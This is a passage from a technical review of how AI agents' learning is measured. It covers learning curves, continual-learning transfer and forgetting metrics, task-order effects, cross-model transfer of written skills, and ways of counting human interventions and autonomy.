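The agent can run its own tests any number of times. It can also submit its work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or more detailed feedback. The harness scores further snapshots at regular intervals without showing the agent the results. Five models each attempted every task three times, and the experiments totaled about 38,000 hours of interaction. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, improved from 39.0 points after two hours to 51.3 after 12 hours, while the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, improved from 23.3 to 31.0 over the same period.

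Averaged over all tasks, each model's best-so-far score closely follows a log-sigmoid, a curve that looks like a stretched S when time is on a logarithmic scale:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the level at which the curve flattens out, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half that level, and $\beta$ is how sharply the curve rises. With $S_{\max}=60$ points, $t_{\text{mid}}=1$ hour and $\beta=1$, an agent would score 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 53 after eight, so each doubling of time after the first hour adds fewer points than the last.

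The curve explains at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's 12-hour average. It also fits each of the six families separately, as well as 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, although only two models did the longest runs. When Zhu and colleagues fitted it to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point.

These fits are less impressive than they sound. Averages of best-so-far scores are smooth and never fall, so several curves with three adjustable numbers will match them well. The log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points, against 0.398 to 0.404 for three other S-shaped curves and 0.717 for a straight line in logarithmic time. Forecasting was also fairly easy, because the models gained only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. Liu and colleagues add that the fit describes how progress levels off but gives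 no reference for judging whether the agent is still using its time well.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot decide between the S-shaped curves, and they prefer the log-sigmoid because they can derive it from a model of how agents learn. They picture each task as a graph whose nodes are small pieces of the score, such as passing one test. Unlocking a node makes its neighbours easier to unlock. In a proof, for example, one proved lemma helps with the next. If $x$ is the share of the attainable score already unlocked, new progress happens at the frontier between the unlocked part $x$ and the locked part $1-x$. If the graph is well connected, so that any unlocked region helps any locked one about equally, progress is proportional to the product of the two:

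$$\frac{dx}{du} = \beta x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow at the end because little is left. The variable $u$ measures how far the agent has got into the difficult parts of the graph. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of graph to search, and the agent searches at a steady rate, $u$ grows with the logarithm of time. Solving the equation with $u = \ln(t/t_{\text{mid}})$ gives the log-sigmoid.

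The derivation shows that cumulative learning could produce this curve, but not that it did. Tasks with bottlenecks, where one hard step blocks everything after it, violate the assumption about connections. The average also follows a single log-sigmoid only if most tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, but the actual task curves include steady climbs, long plateaus and sudden jumps. On the gravitational-wave task, for example, only 27 of GPT-5.5's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, and the largest jump came between hours 4 and 5.

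Averaging hides other changes too. In their reanalysis of EdgeBench and a similar benchmark, AutoLab, Zheng and colleagues found that the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the first and last intervals they measured, while the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. A smoothly rising average can therefore come from fewer and fewer improving runs. On the formal mathematics tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar early scores that later diverged, so even a good average curve for one model may not predict another's.

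Each EdgeBench run covers a single task, as do Reflexion's repeated attempts, so the scores do not show whether the agent would do better on the next task.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

Zhu and colleagues also compared how fast successive models learn. They chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.9 points on average, and defined learning speed as the number of points gained in two hours. Learning speed rose roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). It doubled about every three months, based on a line through the two leading models at each release date. A larger share of newer models' submissions set a new best score, though newer models did not always submit more often.

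The exact rate depends on which models the calculation includes. An eightfold rise in 221 days means one doubling every 74 days, which is noticeably faster than the fitted line. The fit includes only the leading models, so it describes the best available models rather than the typical one. The 18 tasks are also a small, deliberately chosen part of the benchmark, so large improvements on a few could account for much of the average. The trend can't continue indefinitely on these tasks because scores stop at 100.

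Choosing tasks on which models get similar first scores only partly separates learning from starting ability. First attempts score near 7 out of 100, so a floor effect may hide differences in what the models already know. A model that knows more physics might score no higher on its first attempt but make much better corrections afterwards, and its gain would then come partly from prior knowledge.

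Measuring points gained in two hours also conflates a model's speed with its ceiling. If two models have the same midpoint and the same $\beta$ in the log-sigmoid formula, but one has a ceiling of 30 points and the other a ceiling of 60, both reach half their ceiling at the same time. By this measure, though, the second appears to learn about twice as fast.

Two hours may also be too short. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) tested one model in five harnesses on 50 circuit-design tasks. Success rates ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours but only from 80% to 86% after six, so a two-hour test would have exaggerated the differences between harnesses. *Avalon-M1* (2026) used 49 EdgeBench tasks and found that a single agent started faster than groups of agents, which first had to recruit members and plan. The best group overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours, although the two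 finished with close scores.

The finding supports the narrower claim that the leading models became much better at raising their scores within two hours on hard tasks between September 2025 and spring 2026. It is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from better learning.

Comparing the same model's scores with more and less practice is a more direct test. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game with 21 objectives. A model plays the opening segment ten times and can keep notes, but only the better of its last two scores counts. In a separate run, it plays only twice and has to score as high as it can from the start. The difference between the two runs' scores is its learning score, and since both runs use the same model, its starting ability largely cancels out. In July 2026, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had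 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. These results are consistent with EdgeBench's finding that newer models learn more from experience, but results from one game cannot confirm a doubling time.

### What EvoPolicyGym's trajectories show

*EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) limits the agent's practice instead of its working time. The agent writes and repeatedly edits a policy, a program that chooses actions in a simulated environment. There are 16 environments, including car racing, walking robots, grid mazes with locked doors, and robot arms. The agent has 128 practice episodes in each and decides how many to use for testing each version. After each submission it receives scores, error messages and a record of what the policy did. When the episodes run out, the server picks the version that does best on 16 hidden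 validation cases and tests it on 32 held-out cases.

Reward scales differ between environments, so the overall score uses ranks. With five entrants, including a policy that acts at random, first place earns 1 point, second 0.75 and last 0. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.89, Claude Opus 4.7 0.75, MiniMax-M3 0.53 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.36. Each agent ran only once per environment, so luck may explain some of the closer results.

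The learning curves show that agents can reach similar final scores in different ways. Some jump early and then stop improving, while others make their main discovery late. In the mazes, progress usually came in rare, large jumps, and in the physics simulations it was more gradual. An early plateau suggests that a smaller budget would have been enough, whereas an agent that jumped late might still have been improving when its episodes ran out.

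Wang and colleagues also compared the code before and after each edit. They call an edit structural if it adds a new structure to the program, such as memory or a way to search for a route, and parametric if it only changes details like numerical settings. Five environments mainly require the right structure, and the other eleven mainly require tuning. The results below are on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the best agent tested.

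| Agent | Structure-heavy environments | Tuning-heavy environments | Structural edits that set a new best in structure-heavy environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 41% of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 48% of 31 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10% of 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.03 | 0.67 | 3% of 132 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made far more structural changes than any other agent in these environments, but almost none of them helped. Its final scores were low because it explored a great deal without finding a workable design, and a developer would need a different fix for that than for an agent that explores too little.

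The walking robot task shows how the two kinds of edit depend on each other. GPT-5.5 first found a program that could walk and then improved it by tuning its settings, reaching a held-out score of 249. The other three never found a good gait, and all scored below zero. On car racing, by contrast, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same, at 604 and 602. Claude made only structural edits, while GPT-5.5 also spent a short period tuning.

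The table's scale sets 1.00 at the best score among the agents tested, so a score of 1.00 does not mean that the environment is solved. Adding a stronger agent would lower every other agent's score.

### What counts as a unit of experience

Agents with equal budgets in one unit can use very different amounts of another. In the car-racing environment, every agent had 128 episodes, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed about 45 million tokens, including text it had already read, and GPT-5.5 about 12 million. GPT-5.5 learned faster both per episode and per token. If it had used four times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and finished only slightly ahead, it would have been faster per episode but slower per token.

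Counting episodes or attempts measures how much feedback the agent receives. This is a natural choice when practice is scarce, as with laboratory experiments, but it leaves out the thinking between attempts. Counting tokens includes that thinking, but models divide text into tokens differently, and researchers must decide whether to count repeated text, as Liu and colleagues do. A success curve plotted against any of these units can also miss learning that appears only as falling token use on familiar tasks.

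Hours are the easiest unit for users to understand, but results measured in hours depend on the speed and reliability of the service running the model. In EdgeBench, GPT-5.4 had more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after six hours, which may have flattened GPT-5.4's curve. Hours can also pass without the agent gaining any experience. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, every run that used the lowest reasoning setting and was still failing after six hours had last changed the circuit within the first hour.

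However, hours are the only unit of these that also works well for measuring people. Liu and colleagues compared two coding agents with human contestants on one programming contest problem over several days. The agents' progress levelled off during the run, while the ten best humans kept improving and overtook both.

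## Measuring whether gains last and carry over

A learning curve usually tracks an agent's performance on one set of tasks. It doesn't show whether an agent that learned to check expense claims can still check them after a month of booking travel, or whether checking claims made it any better at booking travel. To find out, a tester has to score each checkpoint on several kinds of task, including kinds the agent learned earlier and kinds it hasn't seen yet.

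### The table of scores

The method comes from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another. Training a neural network on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They measure this by recording scores in a table that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit in *PATH-Bench* to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's 2017 paper *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*.

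The entry $R(i,j)$ is the score on held-out tasks of kind $j$ after learning stage $i$, and $R(0,j)$ is the score before any learning. Suppose an office agent learns to handle expense claims, then travel bookings, then supplier contracts. The tester scores each checkpoint on 100 held-out tasks of each kind.

| | Expense claims | Travel bookings | Supplier contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 40% | 30% | 20% |
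| After stage 1 (expense claims) | 70% | 42% | 16% |
| After stage 2 (travel bookings) | 74% | 66% | 24% |
| After stage 3 (supplier contracts) | 76% | 54% | 60% |

Backward transfer compares the final score on each kind of task with the score just after the agent learned it. With $T$ stages,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R(T,j)-R(j,j)\right)$$

The sum leaves out the last kind of task because no learning came after it. Here scores rose from 70% to 76% on expense claims and fell from 66% to 54% on travel bookings, so backward transfer is (6 − 12)/2 = −3 points.

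Forgetting counts only the losses:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\max\left(0,\,R(j,j)-R(T,j)\right)$$

This gives (0 + 12)/2 = 6 points. It is larger than the backward transfer figure suggests because the improvement on expense claims no longer offsets the loss on travel.

Forward transfer shows whether earlier learning helped with a kind of task before the agent practised it:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R(j-1,j)-R(0,j)\right)$$

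The agent's score on travel bookings had already risen from 30% to 42% before stage 2, and its score on contracts from 20% to 24% before stage 3, so forward transfer is (12 + 4)/2 = +8 points. An overall average would show a rise from 30% to 63%, but not that the agent had become worse at booking travel.

Researchers use these names for different quantities. Yang and colleagues count only gains when they measure backward transfer, so their figure can never be negative and would be +3 for this agent. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines forward transfer as the improvement on each new kind of task during its own stage, $R(j,j)-R(j-1,j)$, which would be +30 here. Readers therefore need to check the formulas before comparing two papers.

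Filling the whole table also takes a lot of testing. Ten stages and ten kinds of task require 110 rounds, including ten before any learning. The same table can be used for safety tests, to show whether safe behaviour lasts.

### Forgetting without any change of weights

In a neural network, forgetting usually means that training changed weights the old task relied on. An agent can also get worse at old tasks when its weights stay fixed and it learns nothing. Ke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the developer-supplied harness.

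The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. EnterpriseOps-Gym covers office work, and Agents' Last Exam covers a wide range of software. The tasks are arranged into 17 streams in which the supply of tools, skills or helper agents grows over three to six stages, starting with the most widely needed items. Each task enters at the earliest stage when everything it requires is available. Nothing is removed, so an agent always has what it needs for the older tasks. The streams cover 802 tasks, 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 helper agents.

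At each stage, Ke and colleagues gave new and old tasks to a fresh agent with no memory of earlier stages, so any drop on the old tasks had to come from the larger harness or from chance. The lowest backward transfer was −34.7%, when OpenAI's Codex harness ran GPT-5 with a growing pool of helper agents. The lowest figures were −5.3% for growing tools and −4.0% for growing skills.

These are relative changes, so −34.7% means the agent lost about a third of its earlier performance on those tasks. That drop was measured on Agents' Last Exam, where the agent passed only about 4% of tasks with the full pool of helpers, so a few tasks may account for much of the loss. The paper's overview gives larger drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helper agents, without explaining the difference. Both problems make the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

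Forgetting can happen this way because the base model chooses from whatever the harness gives it. By the last stage, on average 89% of the available tools and 77% of the helper agents were irrelevant to the task. Ke and colleagues compared tasks that an agent kept solving with tasks that it stopped solving. Its choice of helpers had changed by 25% on the forgotten tasks and by 13% on the tasks it kept solving. The main problem was that the agent stopped calling helpers it needed, while calls to irrelevant new ones mattered less. A developer could probably reverse this kind of forgetting by giving the agent a shorter list, but that would not work if training had overwritten the weights.

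A larger harness can still be worth having. An agent with the full catalogue of tools passed 30.2% of the office tasks, compared with 26.0% when it had only the tools each task required, though it used almost three times as many tokens. But its backward transfer was negative, and a developer who tracked only the overall pass rate would have missed the losses on older tasks.

Ke and colleagues then let agents learn between stages. One of the methods they tested, GEPA, rewrites part of the agent's instructions after examining its attempts. Another, Meta-Harness, uses a coding agent to edit the harness itself. With both methods, agents got better at earlier tasks (positive backward transfer) as the tools grew. On Agents' Last Exam, however, learning made agents worse at held-out tasks from the stage they had just practised, by 28.5% with GEPA and 11.1% with Meta-Harness.

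### What later learning overwrites

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) reports a less favourable result for GEPA's retention. The researchers gave agents practice tasks in blocks of 50, first of one kind and then of others. They ran four such streams, which changed the subject matter, the correct procedure, the whole environment, or all of these in turn. The agents all used Gemini 3.6 Flash as their base model and were not told when a new block began.

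They measured plasticity and stability. Plasticity is the gain on each kind of task by the end of its own block. Stability adds up two kinds of loss, forgetting after the block and interference before it, so it is zero at best. Interference occurs when lessons from earlier blocks push the score on an unfamiliar kind of task below its starting point. The table also includes ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from past tasks and shows the agent the one that best matches the current request.

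| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Final gain over starting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +6.2 points | −4.3 points | +3.7 points |
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 points | −1.9 points | +2.5 points |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 points | −2.1 points | +1.4 points |

GEPA made the largest gains but also lost the most. It stores what it learns in one set of instructions used for every task, so a new rule also applies to tasks where it does harm. In the stream that moved between three databases, the share of learned instructions about the first database, on Formula 1 racing, fell from 100% to 40%. As it fell, the agent went from a 7.5-point gain on that database to a 2-point loss.

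The worst conflicts came from tasks that looked alike but needed opposite behaviour. In one block, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the next, users supplied everything and the agent lost marks for asking. GEPA first learned to ask, doing so on 30% of incomplete requests. After the second block it asked on only 11% of them, and its gain on those requests fell from 15.5 points to 2.5.

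ReasoningBank can't overwrite a shared set of instructions, but it had trouble with the same pair of blocks. The requests in the two blocks were worded almost identically, so for 52% of the incomplete ones it retrieved a lesson from the block where asking was wrong. Its gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 to 4.5 points. It forgot nothing in the stream of three unrelated environments, because once it had stored lessons from an environment, it never retrieved lessons from another for requests there. Before that, it had only unrelated lessons to retrieve, and those from a science simulation lowered its score on tool-use requests by 1.2 points.

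Stability needs to be reported alongside plasticity, because an agent that rarely changes has little to forget. Meta-Harness, for example, looked very stable in two of the streams, mainly because it tests each edit before accepting it and rejected at least half of them. When the researchers removed this check, its stability in those streams fell from −0.3 to −3.1 and from −0.5 to −5.5.

The two papers' results for GEPA seem to conflict. GEPA has positive backward transfer in EvoHarnessBench when the set of tools grows, but the worst stability in this paper. The most likely reason is that agents in EvoHarnessBench may return to practice tasks from all earlier stages each time they learn, while in this paper an earlier kind of task never returns. The measures also differ, because stability counts losses but not gains. Backward transfer for GEPA, calculated from this paper's scores, is negative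 in three streams and +2.3 points in the fourth, which has unrelated environments. In that stream, GEPA happened to add new sections to its instructions and keep the old ones word for word.

### Checkpoints after every update

*EvoPathBench*, the benchmark in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tests agents more often. It saves a checkpoint before learning and after each of five opportunities to update, and scores every checkpoint on the same held-out episodes.

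The tasks involve trading in a simulated market built partly from real prices. There are 1,800 streams of five episodes each, divided into three types. Some use one kind of market throughout. Others switch to an unrelated kind after two episodes, to test retention. In the rest, a rule holds for three episodes and then reverses, to test whether the agent can give up a rule that has stopped working. An agent that never updates goes through the same streams.

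This comparison agent also appeared to forget. Its score fell on 23.6% of retention tests between the second and fifth updates, although it had learned nothing it could lose. SkillOpt, a method that revises a written skill, declined less often, on 20.8% of tests, but its declines were larger. They averaged 5.6 points, against 3.1 for the comparison agent, and the worst tenth of its results averaged a loss of 12.7 points, against 7.5. Even SkillBoost, the skill-writing method with the best backward transfer (+0.9 points), got worse on 21% of tests. A good average can therefore hide large losses in a minority of agents. On the reversed rules, no method improved by more than chance could explain.

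*EvoPathBench* also shows that agents don't reliably choose the best updates they write. At each opportunity, an agent drafts several versions of its skill, tries them on familiar episodes and keeps one or none. The researchers later tested every draft on unseen episodes. When an agent wrote four drafts instead of one, the best draft's gain rose by 0.50 points, but the gap between the best draft and the one it chose grew by 0.16. The agent's score in altered markets fell by 1.46. Stricter rules for accepting a draft cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but agents then passed over a better draft in 16.5% of cases. With or without the stricter rules, the agent's own trials agreed with the unseen tests only about 56% of the time. The stricter rules helped mostly by letting fewer updates through.

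### The order of experience

The order of tasks also affects how well agents retain and transfer what they learn. Yang and colleagues first tested this by giving four agents 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two different orders. One agent, CLIN, had the best average score in one order and the worst in the other. The trial was small, with three runs per order, and rankings were steadier on StreamBench's much longer streams.

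A random order can't show why an earlier task helped or hurt, so PATH-Bench controls the relation between tasks. To estimate whether task A helps with task B, Yang and colleagues showed three language models a worked example of A and checked whether they did better on B. They counted A as helpful or harmful if at least two models agreed. They then picked one task as a probe and tested the agent on it before any learning, again after five helpful tasks, and at intervals during the next 100. Of those 100 tasks, 70% were of one type, either helpful or harmful to the probe. The agent never learned from the probe. Retesting one task takes far fewer tests than filling the whole table.

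In the programming tasks with mostly harmful histories, the memory system HippoRAG-v2 had the best forward transfer of eight agents, +7.0 points, but lost 16.2 points to forgetting. Both figures can be true because Yang and colleagues measure forward transfer from the score before any learning, and forgetting from the score after the five helpful tasks. Together with the system's gains, the figures imply that those five tasks raised the probe score by about 17 points and that later experience removed about 10 of them.

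Even with mostly helpful histories, five of the eight agents fell below the score they had reached after the first five tasks. With mostly harmful histories, all eight did. Recent experience mattered most. When five harmful tasks preceded five helpful ones, seven of the eight agents recovered. In the reverse order, five lost part of what they had gained. A benchmark that happens to end with tasks similar to its test will therefore make an agent look better than it is.

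Yang and colleagues added a step that judges whether each retrieved lesson suits the current task and lets the agent ignore those that don't. This reduced forgetting in all 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 16.8 points. Mixing different kinds of task is a less reliable remedy. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, GEPA's final gain on one stream was 5.8 points when the four kinds of task came in blocks but only 0.9 when they were evenly mixed, because competing rules kept displacing each other.

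According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL (Shu and colleagues, 2026) builds streams of coding, research and language-reasoning tasks to test memory and whether an agent can combine what it learned on separate tasks. Ke and colleagues add that it measures transfer and the harm that irrelevant memories do. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) varies the order of tasks, the delay between related ones and the amount of interfering work. Some of its later tasks require a fact, decision or file from an earlier one, so an agent can fail them by losing that information even if its general skills are intact.

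### New examples and new tasks

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) points out that the kind of transfer a benchmark measures depends on how its test tasks relate to its practice tasks. An agent may do better on new examples of a task it practised, on different tasks, or in a changed environment. Its notes may also help another base model. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

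*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six games to measure whether gains carry over several steps away from the practice tasks. Three methods learned on each game, giving 18 pairs of method and game. ACE keeps a list of written advice, AHE edits the harness, and HyperAgents edits the agent's code and can also edit the part that makes the improvements. Xu and colleagues classify each game by whether it mainly requires exploration, reasoning or planning.

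| Test after practice | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|
| Same game, an example the agent had already played | 10 of 18 |
| Same game, new examples of equal difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Same game, harder examples | 14 of 18 |
| Another game of the same class | 9 of 18 |
| A game of a different class (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

Gains were less common on harder examples than on new ones, and least common on other games of the same class. The last row covers only one method, so its share is not directly comparable with the others. Agents improved more often on new examples than on ones they had already played, but the two tests cover different periods of learning. A replay compares the agent just before it first played an example with the agent a little later in the stream, so it covers only some of the updates. The test on new examples compares the agent before and after all its practice. The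 eight declines on replays are therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than they first appear.

Some of the percentages also exaggerate small differences. Xu and colleagues report gains as a share of the distance to a reference score. On one game, AHE fell from 0.903 to 0.728 on replays, a change reported as −179% because AHE had started so close to the reference. HyperAgents did better at a farming game after practising a combat game than after practising farming, but the reported 109% and 100% correspond to scores of 1.191 and 1.179.

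An agent may fail to carry a lesson to a new task because nothing it practiced was relevant. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by choosing test tasks that share a reusable procedure, such as a way of searching or checking an answer, with practice tasks. The procedures were extracted from attempts by three language models at web research, programming puzzles, software repair and office work. Each of the 267 test tasks shares at least one procedure with the 528 practice tasks, but no task appears in both sets.

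Three automatic methods learned from the practice tasks: GEPA, ReasoningBank and Memento, which retrieves the most similar past case. For comparison, Gao and colleagues wrote reference skills from the practice attempts and gave the agent the skills for each test task's group. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over four types of work and two harnesses.

| Base model | Success rate without practice | Memento | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Reference skills |
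|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5% | −2.4 | +3.6 | +1.2 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49.2% | +1.5 | +2.4 | +3.5 | +10.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 36.7% | −0.7 | +0.4 | +5.7 | +5.8 |

The reference skills helped in all 24 combinations of model, harness and type of work, though some gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The practice attempts therefore contained useful lessons. Every automatic method did harm in at least four combinations, and in the worst case Memento cut the success rate on software repair from 46% to 10%. The automatic methods had to write and retrieve lessons without being told which group a test task belonged to, which no real agent would know.

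These results look worse for automatic learning than those of SelfImprove-Bench, where 16 of 18 pairs improved on new examples. Much of the difference probably comes from how closely the test tasks resemble the practice tasks. A new round of the same game has the same rules, while two software repairs may share only a method of checking the result. Scores on several of the games also started near zero, which left a lot of room for improvement.

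Practice can also lower scores on unrelated tasks, and a benchmark that tests only the practiced skill will miss the drop. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent told to improve its knowledge raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 82% to 88%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 65% to 53%.

### Changed environments and other base models

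An environment can change while the task stays the same, for example when a website's buttons move. The trading tests in *EvoPathBench* alter how market information appears or how the other traders behave. Compared with an agent that never updated, SkillOpt scored 0.76 points higher in familiar markets but 0.27 lower in altered ones. SkillBoost scored higher in both, but its lead shrank from 1.60 points to 0.54. These agents had learned at least some habits that worked only in the original setting.

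Results from simulated worlds are mixed. *CLIN* (2023), which introduced the agent that Yang and colleagues later tested, reported first-attempt gains of 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks in a text-based science simulation. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) found no stable transfer in Minecraft. Related experience did not improve results on either tool-making test, and a small gain with different types of wood depended on a single random seed. The Minecraft benchmark more carefully separates learning from the effects of a lucky start or items left over from earlier play. Written lessons may also be easier to apply in a text-based world, where the agent does not have to control a body.

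Developers replace base models often, so it matters whether a new model can use the notes an old one wrote. Chen, Huang and colleagues used one model throughout, as did Yang and colleagues, so their results do not address this. *EvoPathBench* tested it by giving skills written by Qwen3.8-Max to three smaller models, with 27, 9 and 4 billion parameters. SkillBoost's skills raised their scores by 1.96, 0.03 and 0.27 points respectively. Retraining the same models on Qwen3.8-Max's attempts raised them by 2.19, 0.11 and 0.14 points, so the written skills helped the largest model nearly as much as retraining did.

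*EvoAgentBench* offers more encouraging evidence. Its reference skills, drawn from the work of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models, helped Qwen and Gemma models everywhere. The two findings can be reconciled. All the models that read the reference skills had at least 27 billion parameters, and the model of that size in the trading tests also gained clearly. Small models may be unable to follow the notes, or the notes may require abilities they lack. The benchmark also supplied the reference skills to the right tasks, whereas a team that changes its base model would have to rely on the new one to find the notes it needs.

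## Measuring autonomy and human intervention

When people do some of an agent's learning for it, as the EvoAgentBench researchers did by writing reference skills, the agent's score includes their work. Testers therefore need to record what people did during the run. They also need to define "autonomy", because researchers use the word for at least three things.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Autonomy can mean how long an agent works unaided, how much people let it do, or how much of its own learning it directs. Unaided working time is measured from one human intervention to the next. Permissions cover which actions the agent can take and which of them need approval. How far an agent directs its own learning depends on who chooses the practice tasks, who provides the feedback and who writes the updates.

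An agent can have a lot of one kind of autonomy and very little of another. Agents in EdgeBench work for 12 hours without help, but researchers chose the tasks and a hidden judge scores the work. Voyager chooses its own next task, but it can affect only a Minecraft world. An office assistant might have permission to pay invoices but still stop every few minutes to ask a question. Averaging these kinds of autonomy into one score would be of little use to a buyer.

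Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment that depends on the model, the product's design and how the user supervises the agent. The time an agent works unaided and the permissions it has can therefore change while the agent stays the same. For example, if a manager starts to trust an agent more and stops checking its work, the agent works unaided for longer without having learned anything.

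### Who directs the learning

Because self-directedness has no standard metric, Gao and colleagues ask developers to disclose three things:

- whether the tasks and the strategy for evolving were fixed in advance, sampled by a procedure or generated by the agent
- whether the feedback came from human labels, rule-based scorers or the agent's own reflection
- how often anyone outside the agent intervened.

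Jiang's survey uses a "provenance matrix" to record which party supplies each part of the learning loop. The table below applies the matrix to four systems discussed earlier.

| System | Who or what chooses the practice tasks | Where feedback comes from | Who or what makes the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Researchers | The simulation and fixed rules in the harness | The agent, which writes notes |
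| GDPevo, with correct answers | The benchmark | An answer key | The agent, which writes a skill file |
| WebRL | The system, which makes new tasks from the agent's failures | A trained reward model | A training algorithm, which changes the weights |
| Voyager | The language model, based on the agent's progress | The game | The agent, which adds programs to its library |

The table can't rank these systems, because nobody has established how much choosing a task should count compared with writing an update. WebRL generates its own tasks but follows a training algorithm that people designed. An agent in GDPevo gets its tasks from the benchmark but decides what to write down. A single autonomy score would have to assign a weight to each of these abilities, which may be why the field hasn't agreed on one.

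Measuring how much self-direction contributes to a gain is also hard. SEAgent, which learns to use unfamiliar software by exploring it, improved from 11.3% to 34.5%, and Gao and colleagues credit this to its exploration and self-made curriculum. A tester could check this by giving the same agent the same budget and randomly chosen tasks. If the agent gained 20 points with random tasks, choosing its own would account for only about 3 of the 23 points. Jiang makes a similar comparison between self-evolving agents and fixed loops, where the agent directs none of its own learning.

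Greater autonomy can make learning worse. Jiang describes reasoning systems that train without labeled answers, using a vote among the model's own sampled answers instead. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, training rewards that mistake.

### Counting interventions

Gao and colleagues ask for the frequency of interventions but do not specify a unit, and the choice of unit can change which agent looks more independent. Suppose people intervene $I$ times while an agent completes $N$ tasks in $H$ hours and keeps $U$ updates. The simplest measures are three rates:

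$$\frac{I}{N}\ \text{per task}, \qquad \frac{I}{H}\ \text{per hour}, \qquad \frac{I}{U}\ \text{per accepted update}$$

Two others take account of what each intervention involved:

$$\text{human minutes} = \sum_{i=1}^{I} m_i, \qquad \text{weighted interventions} = \sum_{i=1}^{I} w_i$$

where $m_i$ is the time a person spent on intervention $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight for its importance.

Two hypothetical agents, E and F, each process 100 invoices in 10 hours. Agent E twice stores a wrong tax rule, and each time an engineer spends 45 minutes finding and rewriting it. Agent F asks for approval of 20 payments, and a clerk spends 30 seconds on each. E keeps 4 updates and F keeps 80.

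| Measure | Agent E: two long repairs | Agent F: twenty quick approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Interventions per hour | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Interventions per accepted update | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Human minutes | 90 | 10 |
| Weighted interventions, with a repair worth 10 approvals | 20 | 20 |

E needs a tenth as many interventions as F but nine times as much human time. Each measure has a weakness. The rate per hour depends on the agent's speed, so if F worked twice as fast with the same number of approvals, its rate would double. An agent can lower its rate per accepted update by splitting one lesson into ten small notes. The weighted total depends on a judgement about how much each type of intervention matters. The two agents tie if a repair counts as much as 10 approvals, and F comes out ahead if a repair counts for more.

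The number of human minutes depends on what the tester includes, even though it seems the most objective measure. A count of 10 minutes understates the burden if the clerk has to stay near the screen all day in case F asks for something. Gao and colleagues count time spent on review, labelling and corrective guidance as human oversight, so reading an agent's work counts even when the reader changes nothing.

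A report on a self-evolving agent should also list interventions that change the result of one task separately from those that change what the agent learns. The clerk's approvals affect 20 payments, while the engineer's repairs change a rule that E will apply to every later invoice. Any improvement after the repairs is therefore partly due to the engineer. The report should also include the number of times people rejected an update, because people teach the agent when they choose which lessons it keeps.

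Small counts are also unreliable. After two interventions in 100 tasks, the agent's long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 interventions per 100 tasks, so a single run could not distinguish E from an agent that needed five.

### Resets in robot experiments

Robots need someone to reset their surroundings between attempts, which software agents usually don't. If a real robot knocks a cup off a table, someone has to put it back before the robot tries again, whereas the simulation restarts automatically when Reflexion fails to chill a tomato. If a robot practises 200 times and each reset takes 20 seconds, a person spends about 67 minutes on resets, even if nobody ever corrects the robot.

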